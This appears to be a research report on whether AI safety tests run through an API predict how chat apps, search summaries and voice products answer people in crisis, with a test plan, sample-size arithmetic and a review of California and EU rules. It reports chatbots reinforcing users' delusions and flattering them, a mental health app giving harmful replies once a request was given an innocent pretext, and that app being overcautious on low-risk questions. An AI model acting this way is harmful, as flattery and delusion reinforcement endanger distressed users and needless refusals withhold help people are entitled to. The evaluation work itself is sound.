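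About half of the questions came from SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. The rest came from BBQ, the bias benchmark that Wang and colleagues also used.

| Benchmark | Web search | API accuracy | ChatGPT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |

On SafetyBench, the API scored higher than ChatGPT without search but lower with it, because search reduced the API's score by 7.9 points and ChatGPT's by only 1.5. A company that tested only the API would therefore overestimate ChatGPT's SafetyBench score if it tested without search and underestimate it if it tested with search. On BBQ, the API scored slightly higher than ChatGPT both with and without search, although both gaps could be due to chance.

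With search off, an API run and a ChatGPT run gave different answers to the same SafetyBench question 10.3% of the time. That is only a little more than the ordinary variation between two ChatGPT runs, which differed 8.2% of the time. Two API runs differed 4.3% of the time.

The replies differed more in their explanations and sources than in their answers. Without search, 39% of the API's SafetyBench replies contained only the chosen option, while almost every ChatGPT reply added an explanation. With search, the two mostly cited different web pages. Only about 4% of the pages that either cited for a question appeared in both sets of replies.

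A multiple-choice score ignores all of this, although the source page could determine whether someone in distress gets a working helpline number.

### Long conversations with older models

Multiple-choice questions also end after one reply. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two older models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. They tried each of 14 opening messages on both models, in both the chat app and the API. Some of these messages suggested mania, psychosis or a conspiracy theory. Another model played a trusting user, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand and pasted the replies back.

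Two assistants graded every reply for eight behaviors. The scores in the table combine how often a behavior occurred with how strong it was.

| Behavior | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, app | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referring the user to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

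ChatGPT-4o referred users to help about 40 times as often in the app as through the API. ChatGPT-5 made more referrals through the API, but the gap was smaller. Someone who tested only the API would have concluded that ChatGPT-5 was much better than ChatGPT-4o at referring users to help. In the app, the two models scored almost the same, but ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased over the conversation.

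The figure of 40 is rough because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero and rests on only 14 conversations per condition. The gap for ChatGPT-5 is small enough to be due to chance. The large difference in delusion reinforcement for ChatGPT-4o makes it more likely that the app really was safer than the API.

The grading was also uncertain, since the two human graders' scores had a correlation of only 0.41 across all eight behaviors. They agreed more on referrals (0.68), probably because a suggestion to call someone is easy to recognize. The correlation was 0.09 on harmful advice, so those scores are close to useless for comparing interfaces.

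The researchers also found a large change within one interface. They compared their API results for ChatGPT-5 from early October 2025 with results another project collected from the same API endpoint in mid-August. In August, harmful behaviors were about ten times as common as helpful ones. By October, helpful behaviors were clearly more common. GPT-5 graded both sets, so a change of grader doesn't explain the reversal.

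OpenAI described this endpoint as pointing to whatever version ChatGPT was currently using, so the model could change while its name stayed the same. The researchers also reached the API through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI companies, adding another step they couldn't inspect. ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 are now old, so the sizes of these gaps probably don't apply to current models. The reversal is still a good reason to record the date of every test and to run both sides of a comparison at the same time.

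### Which version holds back more

A product can also differ from the API in how much it refuses, filters or hedges. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025, both through the API and on the web. The topics included religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and crime. Human annotators and two AI models judged which reply in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or cautious.

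| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the web versions are consistently more restrictive than the API. Every judge leaned that way for both products, but their counts differed widely. The human annotators found more moderation on the web in 9 of 200 pairs and more through the API in 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Haiku found more moderation on the web in 120 pairs. The judges also often disagreed about individual pairs, so the study doesn't show how large the difference is.

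Results from a separate classifier, which rated each reply on its own, contradicted the pattern for Gemini. The classifier marked 89% of Gemini's API replies and 78% of its web replies as moderated. For ChatGPT, it marked 26% of API replies and 86% of web replies as moderated.

Some of the differences may also come from the setup, because models can treat an instruction differently depending on where it appears. Both versions received the same short instruction about how to respond, but the API version received it as a system prompt and the web version received it at the start of the user's message.

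More moderation isn't always safer. A count of moderated replies doesn't distinguish a warm reply with a helpline added from a refusal to discuss the subject.

### A mental health app in real use

App users also write different things from what researchers put in tests. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, an AI app for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

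Like claude.ai, Ash has two layers of protection: a conversational model that can recommend crisis services and a separate classifier that can show a crisis banner. To find cases that got neither, the researchers had another AI model check every conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 800 conversations, 456 of which Ash's classifier had already caught. Clinical psychologists reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of those, the conversational model had provided crisis resources.

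That left three conversations in which a user got no crisis resources. All three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent, and one contained only an ambiguous abbreviation. These failures made up 0.015% of all the conversations and 0.38% of the flagged ones.

Ash seemed to fail far more often on published test sets than in real use, according to Stamatis and colleagues. On one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, it gave a harmful reply 0.4% of the time, which rose to 10% after a follow-up message offered an innocent reason for the request. On the 30 questions about suicide that McBain and colleagues used, it answered directly 11% of the time.

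This isn't a matched comparison, and several differences favor the real conversations. The test sets consisted mostly of risky or sensitive prompts, while most real conversations contained no sign of suicide or self-harm. If every conversation the classifier caught was a real case, 536 conversations involved a risk, and the three failures were about 0.6% of them, close to the 0.4% from the first test set.

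The outcomes also differed, as the tests counted harmful or direct answers while the audit counted missing crisis resources. A direct answer can be the right one. Ash gave direct answers to just 5% of the lowest-risk questions, which suggests that it was too cautious with them.

The audit could also have missed failures, because the psychologists reviewed only conversations that the AI model had flagged. In the second half of the sample, they reviewed a conversation only if the model had flagged it at least three times out of four, instead of once. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is a lower bound.

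The test sets measured the conversational model without the classifier, so they couldn't show how much protection the two layers gave together. The audit provides better evidence of this. The conversational model responded to 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, so the two layers mostly failed on different messages. For example, one user had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier missed it, but the conversational model recognized it and offered crisis resources.

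### Why a fixed correction doesn't work

In Wang and colleagues' results, the gap between API and app scores varies too much for researchers to test only the API and subtract a fixed number of points to estimate the app's score. Apps scored an average of 3.4 points lower, but subtracting that from all 63 API scores, one for each system on each benchmark, would reduce the average error in predicting the app's score only from about 3.7 points to about 3.4. The correction would probably help even less with new models, because a correction usually works best on the data it came from.

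The correction could be badly wrong for individual systems. Claude Haiku 4.5's corrected sycophancy score would be 69.2%, but it scored 44.2% in the app. The correction would lower GPT-5.3 Instant's API score from 67.6% to 64.2%, even though the model did better in the app, at 70.6%.

Even the direction of the gap between the app and the API can differ between studies of the same model. On BBQ without web search, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Instant did 2.4 points better in the app, while Encarnación and colleagues found that it did 2.8 points better through the API. The 2.8-point gap could be due to chance. The two teams also used different BBQ questions, and one used business accounts while the other didn't log in.

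Which interface does better also depends on the behavior. In Lee and colleagues' injury experiment, the API did better than the voice products on medical advice and worse on safety questions. A company therefore can't use an API score for one behavior to predict whether its app will do better or worse than the API on another. It can only find out how the app handles the message about being a burden by sending that message through the app.

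## Whether to evaluate every interface, and how

If a company has to send the message about being a burden through its app to learn how the app responds, a company that offers a model in five interfaces seems to need five tests. Most outside evaluators test only the model, through the API. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, contains good arguments for both approaches.

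### The case for testing products

People in crisis use a finished product, so testing anything else gives only indirect evidence of what they will get. Common Sense Media assesses risk at the product level because the features around a model also affect safety. Its assessment of Google Search did not cover API access.

Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by one of its parts. An auditor might examine a well-controlled flagship app and miss a riskier product elsewhere, a mistake they call portfolio blindness. An audit can also become outdated through "configuration drift", when a company keeps the same model but changes a prompt, a filter or the rules for choosing which model answers.

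API scores would still be enough if they reliably predicted app scores, but the matched comparisons show that they don't.

### The case for testing models

Testing a model outside a product shows tendencies that the product can hide. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 without a system prompt exposed weaknesses that its app's instructions largely masked. Testers who used only the app would have missed these weaknesses, which mattered to other developers.

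A model will also be used in products that haven't been built yet. Brundage and colleagues focus on the companies that train models because an improvement at one of them benefits many products. They add that an audit of a company building on a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

Testing through the API is also much faster. Wang and colleagues used six general benchmarks with 28,659 questions in total, but cut them to 858 because app tests are hard to run in bulk. They also sent at most 150 queries every three hours, to stay within the companies' limits and avoid bot detection. At that pace, running the full set once through one app would take about 24 days.

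API tests are also easier to repeat, because some API model names refer to a dated version that researchers can return to later. Wang and colleagues used a dated name for GPT-5.4, but the name for GPT-5.3 Instant ended in "latest", so OpenAI could change the model behind it.

### Too many combinations and constant updates

A product has many settings that could affect its replies, including memory, web search, the user's age and the language. Ten settings with two options each give 1,024 combinations, too many to test in every interface. Software testers often cover every pair of options instead, which takes only six well-chosen combinations for these ten settings. This could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular options are combined, so testers should also include the combinations that most people use.

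Frequent updates are a better objection, since the results of a full test may be out of date before anyone publishes them. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the type of check to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would review company governance and other things that change slowly once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor product behavior automatically.

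A small weekly test could do much of that monitoring. Suppose an interface normally passes 95% of items, and the company tests it on 50 items each week and investigates if seven or more fail. If the items fail independently, a false alarm would occur about once every 85 weeks. Each week, the test would have about a 90% chance of catching a fall in the pass rate to 80%, but only a 23% chance of catching a fall to 90%. It would quickly reveal a broken crisis notice, but it can't replace a full test.

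### Using both kinds of test

The two kinds of test answer different questions, and their results are most useful together.

| Model alone | Finished product | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Keep monitoring |
| Passes | Fails | Look for the fault in the prompt, filters, triggers or choice of model |
| Fails | Passes | Retrain the model, and warn developers whose apps lack the same protections |
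| Fails | Fails | Fix the product now, then retrain the model |

A company could run a broad set of model-level tests on every new model and a smaller set, focused on serious harms, in every interface. The model-level results would help it choose items for the interface tests. But it shouldn't use those results to decide which interfaces to skip, because a product can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

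Saltz and Leibowicz point out that models and interfaces also need different evaluation methods. Companies test models with adversarial prompts, but to learn whether a design works, they also need to watch people use it. For example, an automated test can show whether a crisis message appears, but not whether a distressed person notices it.

### A test plan

A company could organize its product tests in seven steps:

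1. List every interface, including versions for children, people who aren't logged in, and phones.
2. Decide which behaviors each interface can show.
3. Set the pass criteria before seeing any results.
4. Send a shared set of single messages to every interface during the same few days.
5. Add whole conversations wherever the interface allows them.
6. Repeat each item several times.
7. Test again when the model, system prompt, trigger or page layout changes.

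The shared messages should include pairs that look similar but come from different situations. For example, one message might mention feeling like a burden after surgery, and the other might add that the writer's family would be better off without them. Testers can use these pairs to report both false alarms and missed crises.

The pass criteria can differ by interface.

| Interface | What a single reply should do | What to test over several turns |
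|---|---|---|
| Search summary | Recognize the risk and give an accurate referral, or withhold the answer and show a working crisis notice | Whether the follow-up box carries the context over |
| Conversational search | Recognize the risk, refer accurately and ask about safety | Use of earlier searches, and the response when the person refuses help |
| Chat app | The same, with a visible crisis notice | The same, plus behavior late in a long conversation |
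| Voice assistant | Say the most important advice early, in a form the person can remember | Whether it repeats a phone number and asks about safety |
| Raw API access | Recognize the risk and refer, with and without a standard safety prompt | The same conversations as the chat app |

Evaluations need a separate criterion for when a search product appropriately withholds an AI answer, because testers can easily misread the empty space above the results. A tester might give the product full marks by counting the space as a refusal, or fail a page that has an excellent crisis notice by counting it as a missed referral. Testers should therefore score the whole page.

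Wang and colleagues removed the app's formatting before grading, which was right for comparing answers to questions. A safety test should also save a screenshot, because a helpline number behind a "Show more" button is less useful than one at the top.

Conversations are harder to compare across interfaces. If testers send every product the same prewritten messages, some won't fit a product's replies. If another model plays the user and adapts to the replies, the conversations will differ between products. Testers could combine the two methods by having the model play the user but send fixed messages at a few important moments. One of these should be when the user refuses help, since most chatbots in the refusal experiment recommended a helpline but few asked what made it hard to call.

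Encarnación and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should account for the access route, the web search setting and the variation between runs. Testers evaluating each interface can use the search setting most users have, then test a smaller sample with search off to see how search affects the results.

### How many messages a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether one interface gives appropriate replies to 95% of risky messages and another to only 90%. A five-point fall sounds small, but it doubles the number of people who get a bad reply. The test should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the number of independent items each interface needs is about:

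$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.09)}{0.0025} \approx 430$$

Five interfaces would therefore need about 2,150 responses. The number changes with the question.

| Question | Items per interface | Responses for five interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Do two interfaces differ, at 95% and 90%? | 430 | 2,150 |
| The same, with a stricter 1% level because there are several comparisons | 640 | 3,200 |
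| The same at the 5% level, with identical items in both, if 9% of items pass in one and fail in the other | 280 | 1,400 |
| Is one interface below a fixed standard of 95%, if its true rate is 90%? | 185 | 925 |

Using the same items on every interface reduces the cost because differences in item difficulty no longer add noise to the comparison. The 9% is an assumption, and a company would have to estimate the actual figure from a pilot.

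Encarnación and colleagues set a minimum of 197 questions for each benchmark, to detect a difference of about the same size. That number matches the formula for comparing a result with a fixed value, whereas comparing two independent groups would take about 393 questions in each. Their design was stronger than this suggests, because they asked the same questions under every condition and treated 197 only as a minimum.

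Measuring changes in rare failures requires much larger samples. Detecting a fall from 99% to 98%, which also doubles the failure rate, would take about 2,300 items per interface.

The 430 items must also be independent. Ten versions of one sentence with different spelling are not ten independent items, and neither are repeated runs. If a company sent 86 messages five times each, it would have 430 responses. But if the correlation between runs of the same message were 0.7, those responses would be worth only about 113 independent ones:

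$$\frac{430}{1 + (5-1) \times 0.7} \approx 113$$

Repeated runs are still useful because they measure consistency. If a message gets a good reply four times out of five, one in five people who send it will get a bad reply, and a single run would usually not show this.

At Wang and colleagues' pace, sending 430 messages would take less than nine hours per interface, or 43 hours if each were sent five times. That is manageable even for an outside researcher. But 430 conversations with ten user messages each would take 86 hours for one run, not counting grading.

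### Deciding where to test first

A company that can't test every interface at once could start where failures probably affect the most people. It can make a rough estimate by multiplying the number of crisis messages each interface receives by the share that interface is likely to handle badly. The numbers below are invented.

| Interface | Crisis messages a week | Assumed failure rate | Failures a week |
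|---|---|---|---|
| Search summary | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Chat app | 40,000 | 10% | 4,000 |
| Voice assistant | 5,000 | 30% | 1,500 |
| Companion app built on the API | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |

The voice assistant has the highest failure rate, but the search summary ranks first because so many more people use it. The ranking should also reflect how serious each failure is. A bad answer in a companion app might do more damage than the same words in a search summary, because the person may trust the app and have nobody else to ask. If a failure there did 20 times as much harm, the companion app would move ahead of the chat app.

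The test is meant to measure the failure rate, so a company should assume a high rate for any interface it has never tested and run at least a short test on every interface. Otherwise, a product could stay at the bottom of the testing list because nobody had looked for its failures.

Outsiders mostly lack the numbers for this calculation, but California will provide a few. From July 2027, companies covered by its 2025 chatbot law, SB 243, must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state will publish data from the reports. Referral counts don't include the crises a product missed, so a low count could mean either few people in crisis or poor detection.

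### When an interface cannot meet a criterion

Users can't reply to a search summary, so it can't ask them a question about safety and get an answer. The company could ask testers not to grade the product on asking such questions, redesign the product to allow replies, or stop it from answering searches that call for such a question.

Separating what the person needs from the usual way of providing it helps determine what to require of each interface. The person who feels like a burden needs the product to detect that they may be in danger and offer a usable route to help. Asking a question is a good way to detect danger, but a summary can partly make up for not asking with conditional wording and a helpline number. It's therefore reasonable not to require a summary to include a question, but there is no similar reason to accept one that misses explicit statements or gives a wrong phone number,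 because a single reply can get both right.

Excusing a product too easily would also give companies an incentive to avoid the harder criteria by building products that do less. One safeguard would be to require evidence that something else in the same interface serves the same purpose as the missing feature. A voice assistant without a screen could skip the crisis banner, for example, if tests showed that people could remember and use the number it read aloud.

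Redesigning the interface is the better choice when a small change would remove the limit, such as adding answer buttons to a crisis notice or showing the most important sentence without a click. Companies should test these changes with people as well as on the software, since a question that looks helpful to a designer could put off someone who values the privacy of a search box.

Stopping the product from answering works only for messages that the system recognizes as risky, so it is less safe than it seems. The company could instead block answers on whole topics, such as fasting or sleeplessness, but many people would then lose a useful answer and be left with search links that might be worse.

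Google could test whether to withhold the summary by running the same searches with and without it and having clinicians grade both pages. If they graded the page with a crisis notice and ordinary links higher, that would be a strong reason to withhold the summary. A lower grade would mean that withholding it looks cautious but gives users a worse page.

### What outside testers can reach

Companies can run all of these tests on their own products, but they have an interest in passing. Participants in the March 2026 workshop behind Saltz and Leibowicz's primer broadly agreed that it isn't enough for AI companies to measure their own systems against their own criteria. They wanted a shared benchmark, and some suggested a trusted third party that could store sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers. AI companies took part, and OpenAI hosted the workshop.

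Outside testers can use the consumer products, but not easily at scale. Encarnación and colleagues used delays between messages and rotating proxies, which send requests from different internet addresses. If a company's terms of service forbid automated use, a researcher who wants 2,150 responses has to get permission, collect them by hand or risk losing the account. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith testers who follow agreed practices.

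Testing through an app also shows the company the test prompts, so it could fix the responses to those prompts without fixing the underlying problem. The changes that Google reported to Common Sense Media, for example, may have been real improvements or narrow patches. A tester could find out by sending reworded prompts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the company can't watch the tests.

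They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can give. The costs are their loose estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | What it adds for testing interfaces | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, with the ability to turn safety classifiers on and off | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months or longer | Deeper access to one or more systems, and checks that the audited model is the one people use | $1 million or more |
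| 3 | Several years | Continuous monitoring and access to all relevant systems and decisions | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Methods for detecting deliberate deception by the company | Several million dollars a year |

They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 not yet feasible. Level 2 would be enough to solve a problem that outside researchers couldn't. An auditor could confirm which model the app uses and remove its protections one at a time to measure how much of the gap between the app and the API comes from the model and how much from the product.

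The proposal deliberately leaves out companies that only build on other companies' models, such as the maker of a study helper. Several of its contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, which could gain from more demand for audits. Even the lowest-level audit costs far more than sending a few thousand test messages. Cheaper public tests will probably remain the main outside check on most interfaces, though they can seldom show why a product failed.

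### California's chatbot laws

Legal duties also depend on the interface. SB 243 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. Their operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

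The law doesn't mention search engines. AI Overview probably falls outside the definition, since it writes a separate summary for each search and can't sustain a relationship. AI Mode is a harder case because it converses and retains context within a session, and the law doesn't specify whether one session counts as multiple interactions. Google might also point to an exclusion for bots used only for purposes such as "productivity and analysis related to source information", but that exclusion would be hard to apply if people also use AI Mode to talk about their feelings.

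Lawyers disagree about how broad the definition is. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims considers single-interaction bots exempt if they serve purposes such as customer service and technical support. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that it might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasted companion apps with "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini", which suggests that the bill had a narrower aim. But the final definition doesn't depend on how a company markets its product.

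The law also treats voice interfaces unevenly. It excludes stand-alone speakers with voice assistants, provided they don't sustain a relationship or tend to produce emotional responses in users. It may therefore require a phone app to refer someone in crisis to help, but not a simple speaker running the same model. This makes some sense if the aim is to prevent emotional dependence, but it leaves out someone who tells a speaker that they want to die.

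For products built on an API, the duty falls on whoever makes the chatbot available to users. That gives developers a legal reason to add the protections that raw API access lacks, but only if their product counts as a companion chatbot.

A second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, comes closer to requiring product tests. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and that OpenAI supported it. It keeps the first law's definition of a companion chatbot. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because a product doesn't have to be designed for companionship to qualify. The law takes effect in January 2027, and most of its duties start that July.

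Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that allows children to use a companion chatbot must assess the chatbot's risks before releasing a new or substantially modified version. The assessment covers the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation", not only the model. A company that relies only on public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other evaluations. The law also requires independent audits, which were in an earlier version of SB 243 but not the final one.

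Two provisions will determine how much testing each interface gets. A company can do one assessment for a "comparable" set of chatbots, but the definitions include no criteria for comparability. A company might argue that its text and voice products are comparable because they use the same model. The injury experiment is a good reason to reject that argument unless the company has tested both. An update counts as substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance, so a new system prompt could require a new assessment even if the model stays the same.

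Adam's Law also changes the interface. By default, children's accounts will have no memory of earlier conversations, except for information needed to keep the child safe. A continuous session can last at most an hour, and total use at most two hours a day. These limits may reduce dependence and the problems of very long conversations, but they could also leave the model without warning signs from earlier chats or end a session while a child is in distress. Companies will need to test children's accounts separately, including what happens when the time runs out. By 2028 they must also begin testing whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

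Companies are trying to influence where these laws apply. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies want state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. In an analysis of another 2026 bill for the California State Assembly, an industry group called the state's definition of a companion chatbot too broad and preferred New York's. A precise definition would help developers, but one that exempted all search products would not cover some of the most widely used AI answers.

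### European rules and federal guidance

The EU's AI Act separates AI models from AI systems, and its preamble gives a user interface as an example of what a model needs to become a system. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for serious risks, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. A chat app or search summary is a system, and unless the Act treats its use as high-risk, the main duty is usually to make clear that people are dealing with AI. A company could therefore evaluate its model thoroughly without having to test each interface for crisis response.

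In Europe, the Digital Services Act also regulates search. It classes Google Search as a very large search engine, so Google must assess the service's risks every year, including serious effects on mental well-being, and pay for independent audits. These reviews could cover AI Overviews as part of the whole search page, where people see them.

Brundage and colleagues compared several sets of rules for advanced AI. They found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models only partly covers the group of risks that includes emotional dependence and help with self-harm. Two American laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, leave that group out. For crisis response, rules about chatbots and online services may therefore matter more than rules about models.

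Encarnación and colleagues note that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, released draft guidelines for automated benchmark tests in January 2026. Such guidelines don't oblige companies to test their products, but they could improve the evidence if they led testers to report the access route, date, search setting and number of runs. Readers could then tell whether a safety score came from the app people use or only from the model inside it.
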